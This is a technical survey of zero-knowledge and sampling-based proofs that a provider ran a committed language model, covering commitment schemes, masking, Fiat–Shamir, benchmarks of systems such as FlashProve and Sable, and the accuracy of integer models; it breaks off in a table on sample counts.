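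The verifier randomly picks one of two pairs, f(1) and f(−1) or f(4) and f(−4). Suppose it picks the second pair and receives 6 and 0. Half their sum is 3, and half their difference, divided by 4, is 5 modulo 17. The verifier combines these into (1 − 4) · 3 + 4 · 5 = 11, which matches the prover's claim. The other pair also gives 11, so a prover that claimed 12 would fail with either pair. With more weights, each step halves the number of values, and the prover commits to each shorter list before it learns the next random number. The verifier checks the steps at random positions. Solberg uses 153 positions, and a false encoding goes undetected at each one with probability at most about 0.72.

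The main alternative uses elliptic curves, whose points can be added together. If a point is multiplied by a secret number, recovering that number from the result is practically impossible. In KZG, a scheme Kate and colleagues published in 2010, someone first chooses a secret number s and publishes curve points that encode 1, s, s² and so on. Anyone can combine these points into an encoding of f(s) without learning s, and this single point is the commitment to f. To show that f(z) = y, the prover uses the fact that f(X) − y is divisible by X − z only if the claim is true. For example, if f(X) = 3 + 5X and z = 4, then f(4) = 23 and f(X) − 23 = 5(X − 4), so the quotient is 5. The prover sends a commitment to the quotient, and the verifier checks the multiplication using the encoded values.

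Anyone who kept s could also compute a "quotient" for a false y and so forge proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a prototype of this type that generates its parameters locally, which is enough to measure how long proofs take but gives no security against whoever ran the software. A real deployment would need parameters from a public ceremony, where many people contribute randomness and s stays unknown as long as at least one of them deletes their share. Other curve-based schemes avoid the secret by deriving their public points from a hash, but their proofs take longer to check. Wang says his system needs no trusted setup and also that it uses a "universal and updatable" reference string. Both can be true only if generating that string involves no secret.

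| | Hash tree with error-correcting code | Elliptic curve (KZG) |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | public choice of hash function and code | secret number that nobody may keep |
| Opening | many encoded values and hashes | one or a few curve points |
| Field | can be small, such as 31 bits | about 255 bits |
| Binding depends on | difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash | difficulty of problems on the curve |
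| Large quantum computer | no known practical break | would break it |

Hash-based proofs are much larger than KZG openings, which take tens or hundreds of bytes. Solberg's prover has to reveal encoded values from every committed column of numbers at all 153 positions, and a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 134.8 MiB. Help Net Security reports that a 1,024-token proof takes 18.78 MB in FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, which also uses hash trees and Reed–Solomon codes. Designers can combine the two approaches by making a hash-based proof and then a short curve-based proof that the first one is valid, but the result depends on the assumptions of both.

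### How masking hides the weights

The toy opening revealed both weights, since the verifier computed 3 and 5 from the pair it received. Sumcheck also leaks, because each message contains partial sums of secret data. If the prover ran sumcheck on w(x) = 3 + 2x to show that w(0) + w(1) = 8, its first message would be 3 + 2x.

*On Probabilistic Checking in Perfect Zero Knowledge* (2016) gives a remedy. Before sumcheck starts, the prover fixes a random polynomial R whose values add up to zero. The verifier replies with a random number ρ, and the two run sumcheck on ρw + R instead of w. Modulo 17, suppose the prover picks R(x) = 6 − 12x, so that R(0) + R(1) = 6 − 6 = 0, and the verifier sends ρ = 2. The prover's message is then

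2(3 + 2x) + 6 − 12x = 12 + 9x.

Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 16, which is 2 · 8, so the check still works. But the weights (1, 7), which also add up to 8, would have given the same message if the prover had picked R(x) = 10 − 20x. Since the two choices of R were equally likely, the message doesn't help the verifier tell (3, 5) from (1, 7), or from any other pair that adds up to 8.

The factor ρ protects the verifier. Suppose the prover claims a sum of 9 when the true sum is 8. To make up the difference, it could choose an R that adds up to some δ instead of zero. This works only if δ = ρ, and the prover has to fix R before it knows ρ.

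The masked message is a random polynomial with the right sum, so a simulator can produce one without the weights. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) describes the resulting guarantee that a simulator can reproduce exactly what any verifier sees, even a verifier that breaks the protocol's rules, if the simulator may look up the secret polynomial at as many points as the verifier did. The mask therefore hides the partial sums, but the commitment has to hide the values that the verifier looks up at the end.

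A Reed–Solomon commitment can hide the weights with extra random coefficients. If the company encodes (3, 5) as 3 + 5X + uX², with u random, then any one encoded value (except at X = 0) is equally likely to be any number in the field. Two values reveal something about the weights, and three reveal them completely. The company therefore needs at least as many random coefficients as encoded values it will ever reveal. This can limit how many requests a commitment supports. FlashProve's lasts for about 16 million requests, after which the company has to make a new one. Song instead checks the encoded weights inside the proof, where the verifier never sees them, so the commitment can be used for an unlimited number of proofs.

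### Removing the interaction

In the proofs described so far, the verifier must send random numbers throughout the exchange. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens uses about 510,000 of them. A transcript of such an exchange would not convince anyone else, because the two parties could have agreed on the numbers beforehand.

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's random numbers with hash outputs. The prover hashes the statement and its commitments to get the first challenge, then adds its next message to the data and hashes again to get the next challenge, and so on. Anyone who receives the finished proof can recompute every hash. The prover can't pick a convenient challenge, because changing an earlier message changes all the challenges after it. For this to work, the hash has to cover the whole statement and every earlier message. If a program leaves something out of the hash, a prover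 may be able to choose that part after seeing the challenge. Such mistakes have made real systems accept false proofs.

A dishonest prover can still try repeatedly in private. It changes something, computes the new challenges, and publishes a proof only if the proof would pass. The error bound must therefore account for the number of attempts. In Solberg's system, the 153 random positions alone would let a false proof through with probability about 2^−73 per attempt. He adds a puzzle that the prover must solve before each new draw of positions, which takes about 2^30 hash computations. With the puzzle, a prover that computes Q hashes succeeds with probability at most about Q · 2^−103.4. For Q = 2^64, that is about one in 700 billion.

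### What the theorems guarantee

Solberg's soundness theorem covers every statement in which the weights committed to in C_W do not give the output y for the stated prompt, seed and settings. The bound above limits the chance that a dishonest prover gets such a statement accepted. It depends on three conditions:

- The hash function behaves like a truly random function. No real hash function is one, so this is an idealization, though a standard one.
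- The committed weights lie in the permitted range.
- Several known theorems about Reed–Solomon codes still hold when Solberg combines them. He is not aware of a published theorem that covers his exact combination, and supplies an argument of his own. The error from this part is about 2^−163 before small corrections, so it could be considerably worse without changing the overall bound.

Solberg's theorem doesn't cover zero knowledge, since his system has no masks. FlashProve's developers have proved both soundness and zero knowledge for their protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. According to Help Net Security, they also used Lean to show that their slower verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. They did not verify the prover in this way, which matters more for secrecy than for soundness. A faulty prover cannot get a false statement past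 a correct verifier, so customers can rely on a verified verifier. But a prover that generates its masks badly can leak weights in proofs that pass every check, so the company also has to trust the unverified prover code.

Zero knowledge protects only what the design treats as secret. The design by Liang and colleagues leaves the architecture public, as most current systems do, so the verifier learns the number of layers, their widths and the type of attention. It also learns the input and output. Solberg's verifier also needs the model's scale factors and its biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. A company with a secret model might want to hide these too.

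Song aims to hide more, including the model's depth, its width and whether it is a mixture of experts, and to publish only upper limits on its size. He has not yet constructed the simulator needed to prove that the faster version of his prover is zero-knowledge, and he leaves hiding the differences between architectures for later.

The definition also covers only the content of a proof. Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof could reveal something about the weights. A failed proof can also leak information. Solberg's prover stops if an intermediate value goes out of range, which is harmless for an open model. With a secret model, a customer who receives no proof learns that some hidden value may have been unusually large. Song argues that even a low failure rate would let a customer tell different secret models apart by sending enough requests.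 His design therefore requires that honest runs almost never fail.

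## Benchmarks of proofs of inference

By November 2026, a single GPU could prove a large model's inference at 40 to 110 tokens per second. In 2024, the prover zkLLM managed fewer than three tokens per second on a smaller model. The recent figures come from Sable and FlashProve, whose developers report proving overheads of 41 to 94 times. They measured overhead in different ways, and the ranking of the two systems depends on the measure.

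### From image recognition to GPT-2

Many image-recognition networks rely on convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across the image. zkCNN (2021) introduced a sumcheck-based proof that treats each convolution as a single large operation, much as Thaler had done with matrix products. ZKML (2024) instead translates a network into the format of Halo2, a general-purpose proof system, and optimizes the layout of the resulting equations to save work.

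zkLLM (2024) brought sumcheck to large language models. It combines sumcheck for the matrix products with its own lookup argument for the non-linear steps and a separate protocol for attention. Its largest test model was LLaMa-2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). Solberg relays that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens on an A100, an older data-centre GPU from Nvidia. It also needed 986 seconds to commit to the weights, but only once.

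zkGPT (2025) is for much smaller models. Its developers found more compact equations for the non-linear functions and proved GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. They also report that zkLLM took 15.8 seconds on the same model, so the new equations did not make zkGPT the faster system outright.

Researchers disagree about how much these two systems prove. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token, and zkLLM as limited to components such as softmax. But Solberg compares zkLLM with his own system as if both proved a whole model. If Gailly and colleagues are right, the 803 seconds cover only part of the work of proving a whole model.

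### Proving a finished reply in one pass

Each token of a reply depends on all the tokens before it. If the prompt has three tokens and the reply has four, a proof that starts over for each new token would process 3, 4, 5 and then 6 tokens, or 18 in total. For long replies, this total grows with the square of the length. A real server avoids the repetition by storing earlier results and looking them up, but a proof of this method would have to show that every lookup returned the right stored value, which also takes a lot of computation.

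DeepProve instead starts from the finished text. The prover sends the prompt and reply through the network in one pass. The network's output at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so its output at the third token is the same as it was before the reply existed. The proof shows that this output leads to the fourth token, that the output at the fourth token leads to the fifth, and so on. Nothing follows the last token, so it doesn't need to go through the network, and the proof in the example covers six tokens instead of 18. If the server had changed a token in the reply, the check at the position before it would fail.

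With this method, Gailly and colleagues prove about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Splitting the work among several machines raises the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute and reduces the memory each machine needs.

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to agents, which are language models that call outside tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. An agent's provider can cheat by inventing a tool's result, even if it runs the right model. zkAgent therefore attaches a further proof to each tool result. One type of proof shows that data came from a particular website over an encrypted connection, and another shows that a stated program produced the result. A single proof then covers the whole transcript, including the model's steps and the tool results. For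 one run of a coding assistant, this proof took 99.74 seconds to make and 0.28 seconds to check.

zkAgent also changes how the integer model chooses its units. If a developer picks the units by looking at sample texts, an unusual prompt can push a number out of range and leave an honest server unable to produce a proof. Wang and colleagues derive the units from the weights alone, in a way that guarantees a proof for every input.

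On GPT-2 with a 512-token transcript, zkAgent takes 0.40 seconds per token, which its developers call 767 times faster than zkGPT. Gailly and colleagues claim a speedup of only 20 to 60 times over earlier systems, yet their system handles 174 tokens per minute, slightly more than zkAgent's 150. The speedup factors differ because of what each system is compared with. A factor of 767 implies that zkGPT takes about 307 seconds per token, 14 times as long as the 21.8 seconds that zkGPT's own developers report for a proof. A longer text or a slower machine might explain this gap. In any case, the times are more informative than the speedup factors.

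### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security, the company's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Enter.co reports that Anthropic credits its model Claude with improvements to the system, which came from applying known cryptographic tools in new ways.

The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses only about 16 billion. At four bits per weight, the parameters still take up about 200 GB, while the GPU in the test, an Nvidia H100, has 80 GB of memory. The prover therefore keeps the weights in main memory and loads them into the GPU in layer-sized segments. This lets it run on one GPU, but it needs nearly 300 GB of main memory.

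FlashProve does its arithmetic in a 64-bit field, so each number fits in one machine word, whereas a number in zkLLM's much larger field needs four. FlashProve also proves 24 requests together, each a window of 1,024 tokens. The batch takes 223 seconds, which gives the reported speed of about 110 tokens per second.

Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes. A customer downloads 6.5 MB for the commitment and another 18.78 MB for each proof. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so a customer gains little from a more powerful machine.

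The only other published result for Llama 4 Maverick comes from an earlier system, VerInf. It took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, or about 51 seconds per token, according to Infobae's account of Anthropic's report. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster. The company Attestable claims speeds closer to FlashProve's, between 53 and 77 tokens per second, but on a different model. It had not published its code when Anthropic wrote the report, so outsiders could not repeat the test.

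FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. It works only for mixture-of-experts models and assumes that the model always outputs the highest-scoring token, whereas most chat services select tokens partly at random.

### Sable

Solberg built Sable at MoonMath.ai and tested it on Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all 32.5 billion of its parameters for every token. On an RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, an Nvidia GPU with 96 GB of memory, a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds. A proof for one text of 16,384 tokens takes 397.5 seconds, while four separate texts of 4,096 tokens take 253.1 seconds together. The long text takes more time because attention requires four times as many comparisons for it as for the four shorter texts combined.

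At a GPU rental price of $2.50 per hour, the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents. Running the integer model on the same request takes 1.86 seconds and costs about 0.13 cents. Proving four requests together reduces the cost to 4.4 cents each. However, Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and whoever checks a batch needs all the prompts and replies in it. A provider can therefore use this discount only if the four requests come from one customer, or if the checker is an auditor who is allowed to see all of them.

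Much of Sable's speed came from keeping the GPU busy. At 4,096 tokens, each layer requires thousands of sumcheck rounds, and every round ends with a hash that produces the next random challenge. When the CPU computed these hashes, the GPU had to wait, so Solberg moved the hashing to the GPU. Replaying one layer's recorded instructions for the other layers then cut the time per proof from 133 to 106 seconds.

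Further gains of this kind are possible, but probably limited. Before building the prover, Solberg used the number of operations and the GPU's published speed to estimate that a 4,096-token proof should take about 38 seconds. The real prover takes 2.45 times as long, partly because many of its sumcheck rounds are too small to use the whole GPU. For the 16,384-token text, it takes only 1.56 times as long as estimated. A much larger speedup would require faster hardware or a protocol that needs less computation.

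The GPU also runs out of memory on a single text of 32,768 tokens or a batch of eight 4,096-token texts.

### The systems side by side

| System and model | Hardware | Context in tokens | Output tokens checked | Zero knowledge | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, LLaMa-2-13B | one A100 | 2,048 | disputed | yes | 2.6 | – | – |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 16-core processor | – | one | yes | one proof in 21.8 s | – | – |
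| DeepProve, GPT-2 | – | – | whole reply | yes | 2.9 | – | 1–3.7 s |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | – | – | whole reply | yes | 1.4 | – | 1–3.7 s |
| zkAgent, GPT-2 | – | 512 | whole transcript | yes | 2.5 | – | 0.42 s |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | one H100, 24 processor cores | 1,024 | one by default | yes | 110 | 18.8 MB | 17 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | one RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | whole reply (16 in the test) | no | 44 | 135 MiB | 19 s |
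| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | one RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | whole reply (16 in the test) | no | 41 | 346 MiB | 40 s |

For zkLLM, FlashProve and Sable, the speeds count every token that goes through the network, including the prompt.

FlashProve's 110 tokens per second looks much better than Sable's 44, but a token takes more work in some models than in others. A simple way to allow for this is to multiply the speed by the number of parameters that each token uses:

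- FlashProve: 16.15 billion × 24,576 tokens ÷ 223 seconds ≈ 1.8 trillion per second
- Sable: 32.5 billion × 4,096 tokens ÷ 92.5 seconds ≈ 1.4 trillion per second

By this measure, FlashProve is only about 24% faster than Sable on a single text. With a batch of four texts, Sable reaches 2.1 trillion and is faster than FlashProve. If we count all 400.7 billion of Maverick's parameters, FlashProve reaches 44 trillion and is about 30 times faster than Sable on a single text.

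Counting only the parameters in use is more sensible, but it undervalues provers of mixture-of-experts models. Sable, which can also prove such models, takes 84.7 seconds for a 4,096-token proof of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B, although the former uses only about a tenth as many parameters per token. The proof for Qwen3-30B-A3B still has to cover attention and open a commitment to all 30.5 billion weights, whether or not a token uses them. Per parameter in use, FlashProve is 6 to 11 times faster than Sable on this model.

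The measure also ignores attention, where most of the work is comparing tokens and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. This favors FlashProve, whose texts are at most 1,024 tokens long. But FlashProve hides the weights, while Sable does not. The difference in hardware probably matters less, since Solberg estimates the two GPUs are about equally fast for this kind of work.

### One token or a whole reply

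FlashProve's default proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only one token of output, the one that follows the window. It shows that the committed model, given those 1,024 tokens, would choose that token next, but not that the model wrote any of the earlier ones. To check all of a 500-token reply this way, a customer would need about 500 proofs. These would total 9.4 GB and take the company about 77 minutes of GPU time to make.

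FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that it made no measurable difference to the speed. This is plausible, because the network has to process every earlier token anyway before it can choose the next one. The setting can accept tokens other than the highest-scoring one, because ordinary inference and the integer model sometimes choose different tokens. Someone has to choose the limits on which tokens it accepts, and looser limits make it easier for text from another model to pass.

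A FlashProve customer also can't tell from the proof whether a reply stopped early. Sable's proofs cover every generated token, the random choices and the rule for stopping. However, the replies in Sable's speed tests contained only 16 tokens, and nearly all the other tokens were random. Solberg found that this hardly affects proving time. A proof took 92.3 seconds with a prompt of real text and 92.5 with random tokens, and proving time depends much more on total length than on how the tokens are divided between prompt and reply.

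### What the overhead compares

The proving overhead depends as much on how fast the ordinary model runs as on how fast the prover is. Solberg's figure of 41 to 50 compares each proof with his own program for running the integer model, and that program is slower than ordinary software. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, processes the same 4,096-token request with 8-bit decimal numbers in a little over a second. Compared with SGLang, the overhead is about 90.

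Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, another widely used program, which ran Llama 4 Maverick on eight H100s. Help Net Security reports a per-GPU overhead of about 72 times across the tests and about 94 times under the heaviest load. Combined with FlashProve's speed, these figures imply that vLLM processed about 8,000 to 10,000 tokens per second on each GPU. It could run this fast because, as Ticong notes, the comparison used prompt processing. A server can process all the tokens of a prompt at once but has to generate a reply one token at a time.

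SGLang processes a 4,096-token prompt in 0.46 seconds, and Sable's 92.5 seconds is about 200 times as long. Sable's published overhead is lower than FlashProve's, but when both are measured on prompts alone, Sable's is more than twice as high.

The overhead changes again when the model generates a long reply. For a 4,096-token prompt with a 512-token reply, the proof would take about 104 seconds at Sable's usual speed. A server that handles only this request needs about 20 seconds, mostly because it has to read all the weights from memory for each new token, so the overhead is only about 5. But a busy server can read the weights once and use them for many requests. With 32 such requests at a time, Solberg's measurements imply 2.4 seconds per request, which raises the overhead to about 43. The second figure is more relevant to a large provider, which keeps its GPUs busy.

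A slow baseline can make a prover look efficient. Sable's overhead for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B is only 17, because Solberg's program generates text unusually slowly with that model. The overhead is 41 when the baseline is processing the prompt alone.

### Waiting times and large proofs

Tokens per second is an average over a batch, so it doesn't measure how long a customer waits. FlashProve uses about 9 seconds of GPU time per request, but it proves 24 requests together, and the batch takes nearly four minutes. Sable's first proof on a new machine took 1,530 seconds because the program had to compile its GPU code. Solberg leaves this delay out of his figures, which is reasonable for a server that runs all day.

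Unfinished software inflates some verification times. Sable's verifier takes 18.8 seconds to check a 4,096-token proof, but it spends only 1.3 of those seconds in the part that Solberg has compiled into fast code. Most of the rest is overhead from Python, a slower programming language. He estimates that a fully compiled verifier would take a few seconds.

Proof size is harder to fix. Solberg has already reduced a 4,096-token proof from 360 to 134.8 MiB, and he plans to shrink it further with recursion, which means proving that the verifier accepts the large proof and sending only the second proof. Most of the verifier's work is about 4.2 million hash steps. Solberg has built the part that proves these steps and estimates it would add about 5.5 seconds. He has not built the part for the verifier's remaining arithmetic, or the masks that would make the final proof zero-knowledge. Wang, whose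 merged proofs also rely on recursion, says his design can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

### Who ran the tests

All these figures come from developers testing their own systems, and most of the comparisons come from a competitor. Anthropic supplied VerInf's time, zkAgent's developers supplied the 767-fold speedup over zkGPT, and Solberg wrote the comparison between Sable and FlashProve. Developers also disagree about which system came first. Gailly and colleagues call DeepProve the first to prove a full reply efficiently, but zkAgent, which also claims to prove the whole process, appeared in a public archive almost four months earlier.

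Outsiders can check the two largest results if they have the hardware. Solberg has published Sable's code and measurement scripts. Anthropic has published FlashProve's code, and anyone who accepts Meta's license can download the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. The test models were all open, although FlashProve is mainly for proving inference on closed models. Using open models shouldn't affect the speed much, because the prover does the same work whether or not the weights are public.

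### Deployment

None of these systems is known to check a commercial language model's replies. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* cites a TechCrunch report that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve. Anthropic's researchers call it "intermediate progress", according to Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026), and Ticong adds that the code's page describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact. Solberg recommends Sable only for open models, and only to auditors and others who can handle its large proofs.

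noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes what companies can show an auditor today, which is a log of the requests they sent and the replies they received. On Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from many developers, even this log is off by default. A log also can't show that the provider ran the model it named.

Proving only a random sample of replies would reduce the proving overhead. With FlashProve, proving one request in a hundred would take nearly as much GPU time as processing all hundred prompts, and proving one in a thousand would add less than 10%. But the provider has to answer before it knows which replies it will have to prove, so it would still need to run the integer model for every customer, unless the verifier accepts a looser check. In Solberg's test with 32 requests at a time, the integer model generated 213 tokens per second, including the time to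 process the prompts, while SGLang generated 366 on the same GPU.

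## Accuracy tests of the models that proofs cover

Current proofs cover an integer version of a model, but providers usually serve a floating-point version. In tests of four models, the two versions chose different tokens at between 7% and 18% of positions. A provider that serves the floating-point version but tries to prove the integer one will therefore be unable to prove some of its honest replies.

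### Why floating-point results vary

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer has to round as it adds. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, keeps eight binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If a program adds 1 to 256, it has to round 257 back to 256, and adding another 1 changes nothing. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 258:

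(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

GPUs usually add in a 32-bit format, which makes the rounding errors much smaller. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows, with examples in both formats, that the order of addition still changes the result.

A GPU uses a small program called a kernel to add a long list of numbers quickly. The kernel splits the list into parts, adds each part separately and combines the totals. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that how a kernel splits the list depends on the size of the batch, which is the group of requests the server is handling together. Requests that other customers send at the same moment can therefore change a customer's results.

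Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that other requests in a batch affected a request's results only through their number, never their contents. With the same type of GPU, software, number format and batch size, repeated runs were bit-for-bit identical, even on different physical cards. The only exceptions were a few kernels for compressed weights, in which processors add their parts to the total in whatever order they finish. Changing the software had larger effects. A major update to Nvidia's kernel library shifted the model's internal values by 1 to 5%.

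A small shift in scores can change which token the model picks when the top two are almost tied. If their scores are 12.31 and 12.30, an error of 0.02 can reverse their order. The changed token then becomes part of the input for every later token, so the rest of the reply can differ too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) measured how often this happens by sending OpenAI's service thousands of requests with fixed random seeds. Replies rarely diverged, and mostly at a small number of positions.

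### Integer models compared with the originals

Switching to an integer model changes the results more than this because it replaces the number format. Solberg compared his integer models with the 16-bit originals and with FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that providers already use.

| Model | Version | Same top token as 16-bit | Increase in perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
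| Qwen2.5-32B | 16-bit | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | 95.5% | 0.7% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | integer | 86.3% | 8.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16-bit | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | 94.8% | 0.5% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | integer | 82.4% | 6.6% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16-bit | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | FP8 | 95.9% | 0.3% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | integer | 88.7% | 1.9% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

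The first two measures come from WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia articles. At each of 296,815 positions, every version predicted the next token from the same preceding text, so a disagreement at one position could not cause others. Perplexity is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual next token. For Qwen2.5-32B it rose from 5.15 to 5.58, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from 19.4% to 17.9%.

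On the two Qwen3 models, the integer version lost at most 1.6 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These losses are small but larger than FP8's.

Solberg looked for the cause of the perplexity gap by making one step at a time more precise. For Qwen2.5-32B, storing attention's queries and keys in 12 bits instead of 8 removed 37% of the gap, while a more precise softmax didn't help. But with 12 bits, attention scores could reach 2^30, far beyond the end of the table of exponentials, so the prover would have to round every score before looking it up. Solberg estimates that this would multiply proving time by 1.30 at 4,096 tokens and by 1.68 at 16,384. On the Qwen3 models, he divided the existing precision differently between queries and keys. This removed 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 53% for Qwen3-30B-A3B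 without adding proving time, and the results table includes this gain.

FlashProve's integer model chose a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of WikiText-2 passages and 9.4% on another, according to Solberg. These results are better than those for his own models, but FlashProve's developers tested a different language model and ran no task benchmarks. They also compared every token in 192 replies generated by ordinary floating-point software with the integer model's first choice, and Ticong reports that no reply matched throughout.

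### How scores stay high when replies don't match

A reply fails an exact match if even one token differs. If two models agree at 99% of positions, and agreement at each position is independent of the others, a 500-token reply matches in full with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. We would then expect only one or two exact matches among 192 replies, and none at 93% agreement.

Benchmark scores are much less sensitive to errors in a model's probabilities. On MMLU, only the highest-scoring answer letter counts. For the median question, the 16-bit Qwen2.5-32B gave its top letter about 4,000 times the probability of the next one. The integer version's ratio was typically off by a factor of 6 to 10, which is rarely enough to change the answer. The Qwen3 models had a median ratio of about 300, so errors of the same size changed more of their answers. On GSM8K, only the final number counts, and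 many different wordings lead to the same number.

Even in ordinary text, a different token is often no worse. The 16-bit and integer versions of Qwen2.5-32B predicted different tokens at 13.7% of positions, but they predicted the actual next token at similar rates, 62.0% and 60.4%.

Models with similar scores can behave differently. On GSM8K, the 16-bit Qwen3-32B solved 54 problems that the integer version got wrong, and the integer version solved 31 that the 16-bit version got wrong. Results changed on 85 of the 1,319 problems, though the net loss was 23. The integer version also began 527 answers in a longer, step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. An evaluator who wants to publish a safety result under a commitment should therefore test the integer model, since results for the original may not apply to it.

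### Serving the integer model

The simplest way to avoid the mismatch is to send customers the integer model's own replies. Solberg's server, which does this, generated 27.5 tokens per second when handling one request at a time, compared with 25.3 for FP8 and 21.0 for the 16-bit model. With 32 requests at once, it generated tokens at 79% of the FP8 rate and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. Better software could narrow this gap, because the server processes only two prompts at a time and uses an older kernel for matrix products. The loss of accuracy would remain, and it would affect every reply, including those for which nobody asks for a proof.

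In return, the provider can prove even the random choice of tokens. Suppose three tokens have scores of 10, 9 and 7, and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is, equals 1. Solberg's program gives the top token a weight of 4,096 and multiplies this by e^(−1) and e^(−3) for the other two, which gives 1,507 and 204 after rounding. The weights add up to 5,807. The program then hashes the seed together with the token's position in the reply to get a random number, and scales it to a whole number from 0 to 5,806:

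- 0 to 4,095 selects the top token.
- 4,096 to 5,602 selects the second.
- 5,603 to 5,806 selects the third.

If the random number is 80% of the way along its range, it scales to 4,645 and selects the second token. All the quantities are integers, so the prover can prove these steps with the same lookups and range checks it uses for the rest of the network. In floating-point arithmetic, the boundaries between tokens would shift slightly from run to run, and the same random number could select a different token. As a small side effect, the integer version gives a weight of zero to any token less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the top one, so that token never appears.

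### Making floating-point results repeatable

A provider could also keep floating-point arithmetic and fix the order of addition. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab published kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B gave identical results. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives the loss in throughput as about 61.5%, while Cankaya gives it as about 20%. The two figures may refer to different versions or measurements, so they don't reliably predict how much throughput a particular provider would lose. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, claims that the kernels it wrote for its V4 models add minimal overhead.

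*LLM-42* proposes generating tokens with ordinary fast kernels, checking them afterward in a fixed order, and going back if a check fails. Only requests that need repeatable results require the extra computation. Cankaya leaves the kernels unchanged and has the server record one extra number, the batch size, each time it runs the network. His emulator used such information to reproduce several Nvidia GPUs' results bit for bit on an ordinary CPU.

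Repeatable results mainly help a checker who has the weights and can run the model again. *DiFR* (2025) points out that even this checker needs the same software and type of GPU, whereas real services often mix several. Fixing the order of addition is not enough for a zero-knowledge proof of the exact result, which would also have to account for every time the GPU cuts off digits. When an A100 multiplies BF16 matrices, it adds eight products at a time and cuts off the excess digits after each group. It therefore cuts digits 640 times in a sum of 5,120 products, as in Qwen2.5-32B, whereas Solberg's integer model rounds such a sum once.

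### Proving that samples lie within rounding error

FlashProve-Next, described in a November 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Song, accepts small rounding errors instead of reproducing them and leaves the provider's floating-point software unchanged. The provider commits in advance to the rule for choosing tokens, a limit on the rounding error of each type of operation, and the weights in the format it actually uses. As the server answers, it records the numbers that pass between blocks of computation. A background program then commits to this record, and a hash of the commitment selects a few blocks at random.

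For each selected block, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded input and shows that the recorded output is close enough to it. For example, storing a number in BF16 changes it by at most one part in 256, so if the exact result is 100, the recorded value must lie within about 0.4 of it. The check of the next block starts from the recorded value, including its error, so the permitted errors do not build up from layer to layer.

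Suppose a share s of the computation is wrong, and the chance of selecting a block is proportional to its cost. One sample then misses the wrong part with probability 1 − s. All of k independent samples miss it with probability (1 − s)^k, so the chance of detecting it is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

Ten random samples detect an error 99.9% of the time if half the computation is wrong, but only 40% of the time if 5% is wrong. These rates don't depend on the size of the model, which makes sampling attractive for large models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also replace full proofs with random samples.

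Ten samples would not be enough in practice, because the Fiat–Shamir transform lets a dishonest provider retry in private until the hash selects only correct blocks. Song allows for 2^64 attempts and wants the provider's overall chance of success to be at most 2^−40, so each attempt may succeed with probability at most about 2^−104. If s is 0.5, each sample halves the chance of escaping detection, and about 104 samples suffice. Song takes 105 samples from each of three groups: computation on the prompt, computation on the reply, and choices of tokens. With a single group, the samples could miss a dishonest reply to a long prompt, because a 500-token reply to a 10,000-token prompt, for example, accounts for only about 5% of the computation.

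The provider has to decide how large a wrong share the guarantee should cover:

| Smallest wrong share covered | Samples | Relative proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 315 | 1 |
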